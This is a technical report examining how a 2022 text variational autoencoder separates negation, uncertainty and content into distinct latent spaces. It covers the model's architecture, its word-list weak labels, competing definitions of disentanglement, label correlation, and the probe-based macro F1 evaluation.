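# Measuring whether a text model's latent spaces separate negation and uncertainty from content

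## Text models with separate latent spaces, and what separation means

A text autoencoder consists of two neural networks: an encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the sentence from that list. The list is called the sentence's latent representation, and in an ordinary autoencoder nobody can say what any one number in it stands for. Disentanglement research aims to divide the representation into parts that each hold one property of the sentence and no other. Each part is called a latent space and consists of one or more latent dimensions set aside for one purpose. It is easy to set a space aside, but checking whether the division holds after training requires measurement, and the right measurement depends on what one means by separation.

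Vasilakes, Zerva and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Representations of Negation and Uncertainty*, built a model with three latent spaces, which represent whether a sentence is negated, whether it is uncertain, and what it is about (its content). They did this because negation and uncertainty matter for sentiment analysis, question answering and information extraction, and because summarisation and controlled rewriting need to preserve content when the wording changes. Their networks are small by present standards. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, a survey of text autoencoders by Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), lists the study alongside newer designs that combine the same idea with pretrained Transformer language models. It also lists sparse autoencoders, which spread a representation over many more dimensions and activate only a few at a time. For all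 of these designs, it is an open question whether each part of the representation holds only the information it is labelled as holding.

### One sentence, three factors

The 2022 study opens with the sentence "Trees might not have leaves". Its content is the proposition that trees have leaves. The words "not" and "might" modify that content and are called cues, because they signal negation or uncertainty. Removing "not" gives "Trees might have leaves", which is still uncertain but no longer negated. Removing "might" and repairing the grammar gives "Trees do not have leaves", which is negated and certain. Swapping the nouns gives "Houses might not have cellars", which changes the content but keeps both cues. Negation, uncertainty and content can each change without the other two, so Vasilakes and colleagues treat them as generative factors, properties assumed to vary independently when someone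 produces a sentence. They take the idea from formal semantics, where negation and uncertainty are operators whose function does not depend on the proposition they modify.

English allows every combination of negation and uncertainty, but that doesn't determine how often each combination occurs. If reviewers hedge more when they complain, negation and uncertainty will be correlated in a corpus of reviews. The study's first research question concerns statistical independence, which depends on these frequencies and is a stronger claim than the grammar supports.

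The example also involves scope, which is how much of the sentence an operator covers. "Trees might not have leaves" allows for the possibility that they do. "Trees cannot have leaves" also combines negation with possibility, but in the opposite order, and rules that out. Vasilakes and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent scope. They assume that each operator covers the whole statement, and they used only single statements of at most 15 tokens so that this assumption would mostly hold.

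### How a variational autoencoder encodes and rebuilds a sentence

The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an input as a probability distribution over latent vectors and decodes samples from that distribution to reconstruct the input. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) adapted the VAE to sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They also showed that a plain autoencoder could reconstruct real sentences from their codes, but that points on the line between two sentences' codes decoded into incoherent strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries".

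A VAE fills the gaps by giving each sentence a region in place of a point. For every latent dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over latent values z. This distribution, written q(z|x) for a sentence x, is the approximate posterior. The model then draws a value from it:

z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

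Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced this sampling method, the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in ε, so training can still adjust μ and σ by following gradients through the sum. Suppose the encoder gives "Trees might not have leaves" a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a negation dimension. A noise draw of −1 yields z = 1.5, and a draw of 0.4 yields z = 2.2. The 2022 paper misprints the formula, multiplying the mean by the standard deviation and then adding the noise. With the same numbers, the printed formula gives 0 for the first draw. It would also add noise of the same size to every sentence, whatever σ the encoder produced. The surrounding text cites the original trick, so this looks like a notation error rather than a different model.

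The decoder takes z and produces the sentence one word at a time, predicting each word from z and the words before it. Training then balances two quantities. The reconstruction term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original words, averaged over draws of z. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) lies from a fixed prior p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single dimension it has a simple form:

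KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The negation dimension in the example adds about 2.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to the KL term. A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would add nothing, but the dimension would then carry no information about any sentence, because it would look the same for all of them. The KL term therefore penalizes storing information in the latent space. Bowman and colleagues point out that without it, training would shrink the variances to almost zero and the model would go back to storing sentences as isolated points.

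The two terms also have a joint meaning. Ideally one would train the model to give real sentences a high probability p(x), but computing p(x) means summing over every possible z, which is not feasible. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, a doctoral thesis on text VAEs, derives the way round this. The exact log-probability splits into two pieces:

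log p(x) = { E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] } + KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)].

The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior p(z|x), the distribution over z that the model implies given x. Nobody can compute it, but it is never negative, so the part in braces, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), cannot exceed log p(x). Raising the ELBO either makes the sentences more probable under the model or brings the encoder closer to the true posterior.

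Text VAEs are prone to posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every sentence and the KL term is zero. This can happen because a decoder that receives the previous words can predict the next one fairly well without z. A collapsed space contains no information about the sentence, so there is no separation to measure. Bowman and colleagues found that most straightforward training runs ended in collapse. They had some success with gradually raising the weight on the KL term from zero, and with randomly removing some of the previous words from the decoder's input. Even so, on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of news text, the KL term was only 2 for their model with a normal decoder. It rose to 15 when the decoder received none of the earlier words and had to rely on z.

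### The architecture of the 2022 study

Vasilakes and colleagues kept this design and split the latent vector into three spaces. They gave negation and uncertainty one dimension each, because they treated both as yes-or-no properties, and gave content 62. The encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. It has two layers of 256 units. A separate linear layer for each space computes the means and standard deviations from the encoder's final state. The model draws a value for each dimension, joins the values into a vector of 64 numbers, and uses it to set the starting state of the decoder, a two-layer LSTM that produces the words from left to right.

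With three spaces the lower bound has three KL terms, each with its own weight β. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

L = −E[log p(x|z)] + βₙ KLₙ + βᵤ KLᵤ + β꜀ KL꜀,

where n, u and c stand for negation, uncertainty and content. The authors set the weights by hand to 0.005 for negation and uncertainty and 0.01 for content. They also used a word dropout probability of 0.5 and gave the decoder the true previous word only half of the time, in line with the remedies for posterior collapse.

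With KL weights this small, the loss is no longer a true lower bound on log p(x), which needs a weight of 1 on every KL term, and the prior only weakly constrains the latent values. Felhi describes low weights as common practice where researchers use a VAE mainly for controllable generation. Work on disentangling without labels has often used larger weights. The β-VAE, for instance, puts extra weight on the KL term because a prior with independent dimensions should push the latent dimensions towards independence. Vasilakes and colleagues tried heavier weights and gradual schedules, and report that neither improved disentanglement and that heavier weights tended to harm reconstruction. Because the prior is so weak in their model, the separation must come mostly from labels and additional training objectives.

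Only the negation and uncertainty spaces have labels. Earlier text models trained their content space to predict the input's bag of words, meaning which words occur in the sentence regardless of order. This is a reasonable proxy for content for most purposes, but a content space that predicts words such as "not" and "might" must also encode negation and uncertainty. The content space in this model is therefore unsupervised.

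This removes a pressure towards mixing but adds none towards separation. "Content" in the trained model means whatever information helps the decoder and does not come from the other two dimensions. The reconstruction term rewards recovering "not" in the output, whichever space the information came from, and the 62 content dimensions have plenty of room for it. The architecture does not guarantee a content space free of negation, so this needs to be tested.

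### Independent before the sentence, dependent after it

The study's generative model assumes that negation, uncertainty and content are independent before anyone sees a sentence:

p(x, n, u, c) = p(x|n, u, c) p(n) p(u) p(c).

In its appendix, the paper then mistakenly argues that because the factors are independent, the posterior must also factorize, as p(n|x) p(u|x) p(c|x). *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) includes the relevant pattern, a V-structure, among the basic dependence structures. In a V-structure, arrows from two causes meet at one effect. The causes are independent as long as the effect is unknown, but learning the effect generally makes them dependent.

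Negation and uncertainty can be independent across all sentences but dependent once a particular sentence is observed. Suppose half of all sentences are negated and half are uncertain, independently of each other, and a reader finds "Trees ▯ have leaves" with one word illegible. The word must be either "never" or "might", with equal probability, so the sentence is either negated or uncertain, but not both. Multiplying the separate probabilities of ½ would wrongly give a probability of ¼ to the sentence being both and ¼ to its being neither. A reader who then learned that the sentence was certain would know that it was negated. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) notes that, because of it, observing an input x often induces strong correlations in the posterior, while many approximations use a product of independent distributions to keep the computation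 tractable.

The faulty step does very little damage to the training objective. The lower bound holds for any q the modeller chooses, including one that splits into three parts, so the paper's final formula is still valid as an approximation even though its justification fails. The step also causes little trouble for the labels of legible sentences, because a reader can usually tell whether "Trees might not have leaves" is negated, and a distribution that puts all its weight on one answer splits without loss. It causes more trouble for the latent values. If a content dimension and the negation dimension can each make the decoder produce "not", then a low value on one calls for a high value on the other, and a factorised posterior cannot represent that dependence. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) identifies the same limitation in conventional VAEs, whose encoders treat all latent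 dimensions as independent for a given input.

For any single sentence, the factorised encoder draws noise independently in each of the three spaces. Across a corpus, however, the means can still rise and fall together. For example, negated sentences can get high values on both the negation and the uncertainty dimension. Independence between the spaces therefore has to be checked on data.

### Three requirements, and no agreed definition

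Researchers have used "separate" to mean several things and have not agreed on one definition. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) wrote that no definition was generally accepted and proposed their own. Vasilakes and colleagues (2022) still found no agreement and used three requirements from earlier papers: informativeness, independence and invariance.

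**Informativeness** is how well a latent space predicts the factor it is meant to hold. The term comes from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), in which Eastwood and Williams train a regressor to predict each factor from the latent code and use its error as the score. They distinguish informativeness from disentanglement in the narrower sense, where each latent variable captures at most one factor, and from completeness, where a single variable captures each factor. They also warn that the score depends on the regressor. On images of a teapot with varying pose and colour, a linear regressor had an average error of 0.37 on the code of a VAE and 0.23 on that of another model, InfoGAN. With a random forest, which can pick up non-linear relations, the errors were 0.09 for the VAE and 0.13 for InfoGAN, so the VAE now did better. A claim that a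 space "contains" negation is therefore incomplete without the kind of predictor used to find it.

**Independence** is the requirement easiest to misread. Vasilakes and colleagues ask that the representations of different factors lie in independent vector spaces, and they cite Higgins and colleagues for this. Higgins and colleagues start from changes to the world, such as moving an object on a grid or altering its colour. They call a representation disentangled if it divides into subspaces that each respond to one kind of change and are unaffected by all the others. A subspace may have any number of dimensions, so a 62-dimensional content space is as acceptable as a one-dimensional negation space. This differs from statistical independence, which means that the values in one space carry no information about the values in another across the data. Vasilakes and colleagues use the statistical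 sense in their 2022 research question, and this report uses it from here on.

The definition of Higgins and colleagues also implies that some factors cannot be separated at all. They give the example of rotating an object about three axes. The result depends on the order of the rotations, so no representation can give each axis its own subspace. Order also matters for negation and possibility as logical operators, since "possibly not" and "not possibly" differ in meaning. But if they are treated as a pair of yes-or-no labels, flipping both gives the same result in either order. The 2022 model can at best separate these labels, which are coarser than the operators of formal semantics that motivated it.

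**Invariance** is the condition in which a latent space stays the same when only a non-target factor changes, a non-target factor being any factor other than the one the space is for. "Trees do not have leaves" and "Trees might not have leaves" should land on the same negation value. The study cites Higgins and colleagues again here, together with Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, who break the idea into two conditions. Applied to the negation space, they run as follows:

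- Consistency: hold the negation value fixed, redraw everything else and decode. The negation status of the output must not change.
- Restrictiveness: change only the negation value and decode. Nothing but the negation status may change.

Consistency means that the expected value of ‖e(g(zₙ, rest)) − e(g(zₙ, rest′))‖² is zero, where g is the decoder, e is an ideal reader that extracts a sentence's negation status, and rest and rest′ are separate draws made with zₙ held fixed. Neither condition implies the other. Among a large collection of trained image models, Shu and colleagues found one with a latent dimension that always determined an object's colour but also altered other properties. In another model, a dimension changed only the colour, but which colour it gave depended on the remaining dimensions. The textual counterpart of the first would be a negation value that reliably inserts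 "not" but also turns the trees into houses. Both conditions can also be stated for the encoder, by varying the sentences and observing the latent values, which is how the 2022 study words its requirement.

A model can pass tests of invariance and still fail a test of statistical independence. Suppose a model's negation value always equals the negation label and its uncertainty value always equals the uncertainty label, and we run it on reviews whose writers mostly hedge when they negate. Each value responds only to its own factor, so the model passes the tests of consistency and restrictiveness. But the labels are correlated, so the values are too, and the model fails a test of statistical independence. Shu and colleagues make this argument against definitions based on mutual information (MI), a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their own conditions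 avoid the problem because they redraw some values while holding others fixed. Testing those conditions requires controlled changes to sentences or latent values, whereas measuring a correlation requires only a corpus.

Invariance may not need a separate place on the list. Eastwood and Williams think it arises when a code is both informative and disentangled, and in the ideal case they are surely right. Trained models fall short of that ideal, and recent definitions allow for this. Zhang and colleagues describe a latent space with one subspace per factor and a residual for everything else. Variation in a factor is confined to its own subspace, up to a stated tolerance for leakage, which is information about a non-target factor that can be recovered from a space. Under this definition, separation is a matter of degree, and the unsupervised content space of the 2022 study corresponds to the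 residual.

To bring their model closer to the three requirements, Vasilakes and colleagues compared three additions to the lower bound. The supervised objective (INF) trains a linear classifier on each of the two labelled spaces to predict that space's own factor, and passes the error back to the encoder. The adversarial objective (ADV) trains more classifiers to predict the non-target factors from each space, and adjusts the encoder to bring their predictions as close to chance as possible. The MI-minimising objective (MIN) lowers an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between each pair of spaces. INF and ADV both require every training sentence to be labelled for negation and uncertainty.

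## Where the labels for negation and uncertainty come from

The supervised and adversarial objectives, and almost every test of the finished model, compare latent values with labels. A space's negation score therefore measures how well the space predicts whatever was labelled as negation. In the 2022 study, linguists had marked cues by hand in a small corpus of reviews, but two simple word-based classifiers produced most of the labels.

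### What the annotators marked

The hand-made labels come from the SFU Review Corpus, 400 reviews of books, films, music, hotels and consumer products from the website Epinions.com. Konstantinova, de Sousa and colleagues (2012) describe the annotation in *A review corpus annotated for negation, speculation and their scope*. One linguist marked the cues for negation and speculation (their term for uncertainty), and the scope of each cue, in all 17,263 sentences. A second linguist independently annotated 10% of the reviews. Their agreement on cues, corrected for chance, was 0.93 for negation and 0.89 for speculation, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less often about scope, especially for speculation, but labelling a whole statement requires only the cues.

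The words "not" and "no" make up 55% of the 3,527 negation cues in this corpus. The annotators found more than 100 different speculation cues, and the four most frequent ("if", "or", "can" and "would") account for 57% of the total. Some of these have little to do with doubt. In *Annotating Negation and Speculation*, an earlier paper on the guidelines, Konstantinova and de Sousa (2011) mark "isn't" as negation and "or" as speculation in the sentence "It isn't vulgar or sexual", although they read it as a denial of both. Deriving a statement-level label from those cues would mark this plain denial as uncertain. They also treat "not sure" as a single speculation cue, so by their rules "I'm not sure" is uncertain but not negated.

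### From marked cues to weak labels

Many SFU sentences are longer than 30 tokens, and early versions of the autoencoder reconstructed them poorly. Vasilakes and colleagues split them at the conjunctions that the corpus marks as joining statements, then discarded anything longer than 15 tokens, which left about 14,000 sentences. Each sentence got two yes-or-no labels, one for negation and one for uncertainty. They avoided finer grades of certainty because annotators in earlier research had applied them inconsistently.

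Splitting sentences into claims also changes how often the two labels occur together. Khandelwal and Britto (2020), in *Multitask Learning of Negation and Speculation using Transformers*, explain cues with the sentence "We found that T cells were not present, perhaps indicating an immuno deficiency". "Not" applies only to "present", and "perhaps" only to what follows it. The sentence as a whole would be labelled both negated and uncertain, but after splitting, the first claim is only negated and the second is only uncertain.

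The 14,000 sentences were too few for the model to learn fluent reconstructions, so Vasilakes and colleagues trained two naive Bayes classifiers on the SFU training sentences and used them to label 100,000 sentences from Amazon reviews. In a second experiment, they labelled a much larger set of Yelp reviews the same way. Such machine-made labels are called weak labels. Each classifier checks for 20 words that the researchers chose for their statistical association with the label in the SFU training data. They tried between 3 and 30 words, and 20 worked best for both classifiers.

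| Classifier | The 20 words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Negative words: not, n't, no, never, cannot, dont, without. Verbs and verb fragments: do, does, did, have, need, ca, wo. Others: i, it, any, either, even, but | 0.946 | 0.880 | 0.909 |
| Uncertainty | Modal verbs: might, may, could, can, would, should, must. Adverbs: perhaps, probably, maybe. Other verbs: think, seem, seems, seemed, be. Others: if, or, either, you, i | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.954 |

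The fragments "ca" and "wo" appear because the paper's software splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", and "won't" into "wo" and "n't". Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, and F1 combines the two. All three scores are for SFU test sentences. The paper does not report how accurate the weak labels are on Amazon or Yelp, where the vocabulary differs from SFU's.

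The classifiers' rule is simple enough to write down. For negation it is

log-odds(negated) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = ln[pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))].

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, pᵢ is the share of negated training sentences that contain the word, and qᵢ is the share of other training sentences that contain it. The constant b accounts for how common negation is and for the evidence from each word's absence. If a word occurs in 40% of negated sentences and 1% of the rest, its weight is ln 66, or about 4.2. The classifier labels a sentence negated when the total is above zero. Word order, scope and words outside the list don't affect the label.

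Most of the sentences have weak labels. At most about 11% of the 123,099 sentences in SFU+Amazon, and at most 4% of the 399,498 in SFU+Yelp, can have labels derived from human annotation. The test sets also mix human-derived and weak labels. If all 100,000 sampled Amazon sentences went into training, the paper's totals imply that roughly two thirds of the SFU+Amazon development and test sentences have weak labels.

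### What a space can score well by detecting

An encoder needs only the weighted sum above to reproduce the weak labels. A one-dimensional negation space that held only that number would predict every weak label correctly. Vasilakes and colleagues report an F1 of up to 0.969 for predicting negation from the negation space on the mixed test set, which is higher than the 0.909 that the labelling classifier achieves against the annotators. One would expect this pattern if the encoder had largely learned the classifier's rule, although it could also have learned some cues from the SFU sentences that the classifier doesn't have.

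The rule's labels sometimes differ from what a sentence means. Under the SFU guidelines, "I am not sure it works" would be uncertain and not negated. The negation list matches "i", "not" and "it", while the uncertainty list matches only "i", so the classifiers would most likely label the sentence negated and certain. "Guess it works" expresses a guess but contains no word from the uncertainty list. "I would never stay there again", a sentence from the SFU+Amazon test set, expresses no doubt but contains two words from that list.

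For negation, detecting cues is close to the real task. Khandelwal and Britto noted in 2020 that hand-written rules still beat neural networks at finding cues, which they attributed to small datasets. Relying on cues is more damaging to claims about uncertainty, because English expresses uncertainty in so many ways. In either case, a high score supports the claim that the space detects certain cues. Showing that it represents more than those cues would require test sentences in which the cues and the meaning disagree.

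The two word lists also share the words "i" and "either". "Either" can introduce alternatives ("either the battery or the charger") or accompany a negation ("it doesn't fit either"). If a shared word has a positive weight in both classifiers, it raises a sentence's score for both labels, which makes the weak labels more correlated than the properties they stand for. "I" is so common in reviews that even a small weight would affect many borderline sentences. The paper doesn't give the weights, so the size of this effect is unknown.

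### Labels from a parser or a template

*Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Mercatali and Freitas, 2021) labelled five factors in Yelp reviews with Stanza, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, instead of a trained word list. These labels depend on the role a word plays, so a stray "it" cannot change them. However, the parser's mistakes become mistakes in the labels, and the method works only for properties that grammar marks. No grammatical category of English covers "might", "probably" and "I guess" together, so a parser alone could not supply the uncertainty label that the SFU annotators intended.

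Templates avoid labelling errors because the program that writes each sentence also sets its properties. The template-based dataset dSentences, created for the thesis *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing (NLP) using Variational Autoencoders (VAE)*, combines each verb–object pair from a list with every combination of values for seven other factors: negation, tense, sentence type, style, gender, and the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. This gives 576,000 sentences, though Mercatali and Freitas put the dataset at 37,000. In the full set, every combination occurs equally often, so all the factors are statistically independent.

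dSentences is therefore a good test of whether a model can separate negation from tense when the two are independent in the data. But it has no uncertainty factor, so it cannot replace the SFU data. Templates also tend to express each factor in the same few ways, which makes the cue shortcut even easier. Because the factors are independent by construction, results on dSentences don't show whether a model can separate them in reviews, whose writers choose their combinations for a reason.

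### Does English keep negation and uncertainty apart?

The study takes its premise of independence from formal semantics, but scope complicates it. If p stands for "trees have leaves", ¬ for "not" and ◇ for "possibly", then "Trees might not have leaves" is ◇¬p and "Trees cannot have leaves" is ¬◇p. The second sentence contains both operators but expresses no uncertainty. Whether a statement is uncertain can therefore depend on where the negation applies, even though each operator's meaning stays the same.

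The SFU annotation handles this word by word. "Can" is its third most frequent speculation cue, whereas "can't" counts as a negation cue. The weak labels make the same distinction, since "cannot" and "ca" appear only on the negation list and "can" only on the uncertainty list. If the code had spelled "cannot" as two words, "Trees can not have leaves" would have matched both lists. This would have moved the sentence towards a different uncertainty label without changing its most natural meaning.

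In "I don't think trees have leaves", the negation grammatically belongs to "think", but speakers usually mean that they think trees *don't* have leaves. Linguists call this neg-raising. In a similar sentence containing "I didn't think", Konstantinova and de Sousa mark "didn't" as a negation cue and "think" as a speculation cue inside its scope. The sentence is therefore labelled as containing both negation and uncertainty, which seems right on either reading. But to remove the uncertainty and keep the negation, one has to delete "I think" and move "don't" to the other verb.

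English also expresses uncertainty by negating expressions of certainty, as in "I'm not sure" and "I don't know". Konstantinova and de Sousa call negation and speculation "interrelated", citing 1997 work by the linguist de Haan. Khandelwal and Britto found that a network trained on negation and speculation together did better than networks trained on each alone. This is consistent with the two sharing linguistic structure, but the joint network may also have done better because it had more annotations to learn from.

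The premise of the 2022 study therefore holds only in a weak form. English allows every combination of the two labels, but a single word can change both at once.

### How often the labels occur together

Konstantinova and colleagues report the share of sentences that are negated and the share that are speculative, but not the share that are both. Vasilakes and colleagues report the same two shares for their combined datasets, also without the overlap. The last column below gives the share that would be both if negation and speculation were independent, calculated by multiplying the two shares.

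| Data | Sentences | Negated | Uncertain | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFU as annotated | 17,263 | 18.1% | 22.7% | 4.1% |
| SFU+Amazon test set | 6,579 | 20.4% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| SFU+Yelp test set | 3,118 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.3% |

Uncertain sentences outnumber negated ones in the original corpus, but the reverse is true in both test sets. The different review sites could explain this. Preparing the data may also contribute, since splitting sentences at conjunctions and discarding long ones probably removes many conditionals and lists of alternatives.

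Suppose that 6% of the SFU+Amazon test sentences were both negated and uncertain, about twice the share that independence predicts. Then 29% of negated sentences would be uncertain, against 12% of the others. The correlation between the labels would be 0.20 and their mutual information about 0.018 nats. Now imagine a perfect negation space, whose value zₙ always reveals the negation label n and contains nothing else. It would still help a classifier guess the uncertainty label u, because n does. In general, if zₙ determines n and zᵤ determines u, then

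I(zₙ; u) ≥ I(n; u) and I(zₙ; zᵤ) ≥ I(n; u),

where I is mutual information. A leakage test would report information about uncertainty in this negation space even though the encoder had put none there beyond the negation label itself.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no model can encode correlated factors in independent subspaces, even with a label for every factor, and that forcing mutual information down makes performance worse. The 2022 study's training objective does force it down. The 2021 paper instead proposes minimising the mutual information *conditioned on* the correlated attributes. For text, this would mean checking that, among sentences with the same negation label, the negation values carry no information about uncertainty, which is true of the perfect space in the example.

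Correlated factors also cause a problem for training without labels. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports on 4,260 models trained on data with such factors. Existing methods failed to separate the correlated factors, and the models' latent dimensions became statistically entangled. The paper also proves that a generative model that matches the distribution of such data cannot be disentangled. In the example above, a decoder that receives independently drawn negation and uncertainty values, and expresses them accurately, will write sentences that are both negated and uncertain 3.1% of the time. To match a corpus in which the figure is 6%, it has to let the value for one factor influence the other factor. Vasilakes and colleagues assume independent priors, so the same conflict applies to their generative model, though their low KL weights mean that the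 prior has little effect. In the 2020 experiments, a small number of labels was enough to realign the entangled dimensions after training.

The correlation between the two labels in the 2022 data can only be estimated indirectly. With the supervised objective, the negation space predicts negation almost perfectly and has 0.013 nats of mutual information with the uncertainty label. By the first inequality, the mutual information between the two labels can't be much higher than that. This would mean that roughly 1% to 5.5% of test sentences have both labels, which is consistent with the 3.1% expected under independence. The estimate is rough because neither the predictions nor the MI values are exact, but it suggests that label correlation forces only a little leakage between these two spaces.

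Some newer methods do not require statistical independence. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, say the usual assumption of independent factors is often unrealistic. They require only that the support factorises, meaning that every combination of values is possible, however rare. This is close to what the linguistic argument establishes for negation and uncertainty. On benchmarks with correlated factors, their method improved on existing ones by more than 60% in some cases. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) instead trains an image model so that recombined factors still give valid images. When one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated, one disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. That drop is too small to mean much, given three training runs per setting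 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the uncorrelated case.

Content may also be correlated with both labels. In the SFU corpus, 13.4% of sentences in music reviews are negated and 15.1% are speculative, compared with 23.7% and 26.0% in film reviews. A good content space will encode whether a review is about music or films, and will therefore predict both labels slightly better than chance. The published percentages imply that product category alone provides only about 0.004 nats of information about negation and 0.006 about speculation. Finer details of content could matter more, since someone writing about a broken phone is more likely to use "not" than someone writing about one that works. The 2022 study has no content labels with which to measure that connection.

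## Testing whether each space predicts its own factor

Informativeness is the easiest of the three requirements to test, because it takes only a trained encoder and some labelled sentences. Vasilakes and colleagues followed Eastwood and Williams and trained probes, which are classifiers that see only the latent values and try to predict a label from them. For the negation space, the test runs as follows:

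1. The encoder gives each test sentence a mean and a standard deviation on the negation dimension.
2. The researchers draw 30 values per sentence from that distribution.
3. A logistic regression predicts from the drawn value whether the sentence has the "negated" label.
4. They compute precision, recall and F1, and average each over the 30 draws.

The logistic regression has two adjustable numbers, w and b:

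P(negated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + b)).

The probe predicts "negated" when this probability is above ½. In a one-dimensional space, this happens on one side of a single threshold, z = −b/w.

Drawing values instead of using the mean makes the test sensitive to the encoder's noise. Suppose the cut is at 1 and "Trees might not have leaves" has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then about 2% of draws will fall on the wrong side. The 30 draws average out this noise, but they don't show how much the scores would change if someone retrained the model from a different random start.

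### Macro F1 and the level of chance

For a single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and always lies between the two. For the plain VAE's negation space, however, the study reports a precision of 0.561, a recall of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.530, which is lower than both. The likely explanation is macro-averaging, which means computing each score once for the negated sentences and once for all the others, then taking the plain average:

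macro F1 = ½ (F1 for negated + F1 for not negated).

Average F1 can fall below both average precision and average recall. For example, negated sentences make up 20.4% of the SFU+Amazon test set. A probe that found 70% of them but also wrongly flagged 47% of the other sentences would have a precision of 0.28, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.40 for the negated class. For the other class, it would have a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.66. The averages would be 0.57, 0.615 and 0.53, very close to the published figures.

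Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, note that researchers also use the name "macro F1" for a different formula, the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall. The two formulas can give results that differ by as much as 0.5. The second formula can't explain the study's numbers, because it would also give a result between 0.561 and 0.615. The labelling classifiers' scores also look macro-averaged, because the negation classifier's reported F1 is slightly below the harmonic mean of its precision and recall.

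Macro-averaging changes what counts as a bad score. *MoVa*, a paper on classifying moral values, works out the F1 of a classifier that guesses at random but predicts the positive class as often as it really occurs. *MoVa* (2025) shows that its precision and recall both equal the share of positives, and so does its F1. For negation that would be 0.204. The same reasoning gives 0.796 for the other class, and the average is exactly 0.5. Other ways of guessing do worse:

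| Guessing strategy | F1, negated | F1, not negated | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "negated" | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| "Negated" 20.4% of the time | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "Negated" half the time | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Always "negated" | 0.34 | 0 | 0.17 |

The first strategy is right for 79.6% of sentences, so it would look respectable on accuracy alone. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that random guessing between two classes has an expected F1 of at most 0.5, which it reaches only when the guesses match the class shares. Macro recall is simpler to interpret because every random strategy gets 0.5. The plain VAE's macro recall of 0.615 therefore indicates that its negation space contains a little information about negation, even though its F1 of 0.530 is hardly better than the best guessing.

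### The supervised objective

The plain VAE has no reason to put negation in the dimension reserved for it. The supervised objective (INF) supplies one. During training, a linear classifier reads the negation value z and outputs a probability ŷ that the sentence is negated, using the same formula as the probe. Its error is the binary cross-entropy,

L = −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)],

where y is 1 for a negated sentence and 0 otherwise. If a sentence is negated and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. A second classifier does the same for uncertainty. Training adds both losses to the VAE's own loss with a weight of 1.

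The slope of the loss with respect to z is (ŷ − y)w. If w is positive and the classifier gives a negated sentence too low a probability of negation, training increases z, and the reparameterisation trick lets the gradient reach the encoder's mean and standard deviation. Over many sentences, the encoder learns to put negated sentences on one side of the cut and the rest on the other, with little enough noise that their sampled z values stay there.

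The KL term does almost nothing to stop the encoder from removing most of the classifier's loss. In the training data, 22.7% of sentences are negated, and a classifier that always predicted this rate would have an average loss of 0.54. With the study's small KL weight, the 2.3 nats for "Trees might not have leaves" add only about 0.012 to the training loss.

### How well the spaces predict their own labels

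The table gives the macro F1 for predicting negation from the negation space and uncertainty from the uncertainty space. ADV is the adversarial objective, and MIN is the objective that minimises mutual information (MI).

| Training objective | Negation, SFU+Amazon | Uncertainty, SFU+Amazon | Negation, SFU+Yelp | Uncertainty, SFU+Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.530 | 0.562 | 0.555 | 0.560 |
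| INF | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| INF + ADV | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| INF + MIN | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| All three | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.940 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from supervision. Vasilakes and colleagues also tried the adversarial and MI-minimising objectives without supervision, and neither did better than the plain VAE. Adding both to the supervised objective raised the negation score on SFU+Amazon by only 0.006. Sampling error alone is about 0.003 on the 6,579 test sentences, so this gain could easily be noise. The uncertainty score rose by 0.023, which is too much for sampling error to explain, but this gain did not recur on Yelp, and differences between training runs could account for some of it.

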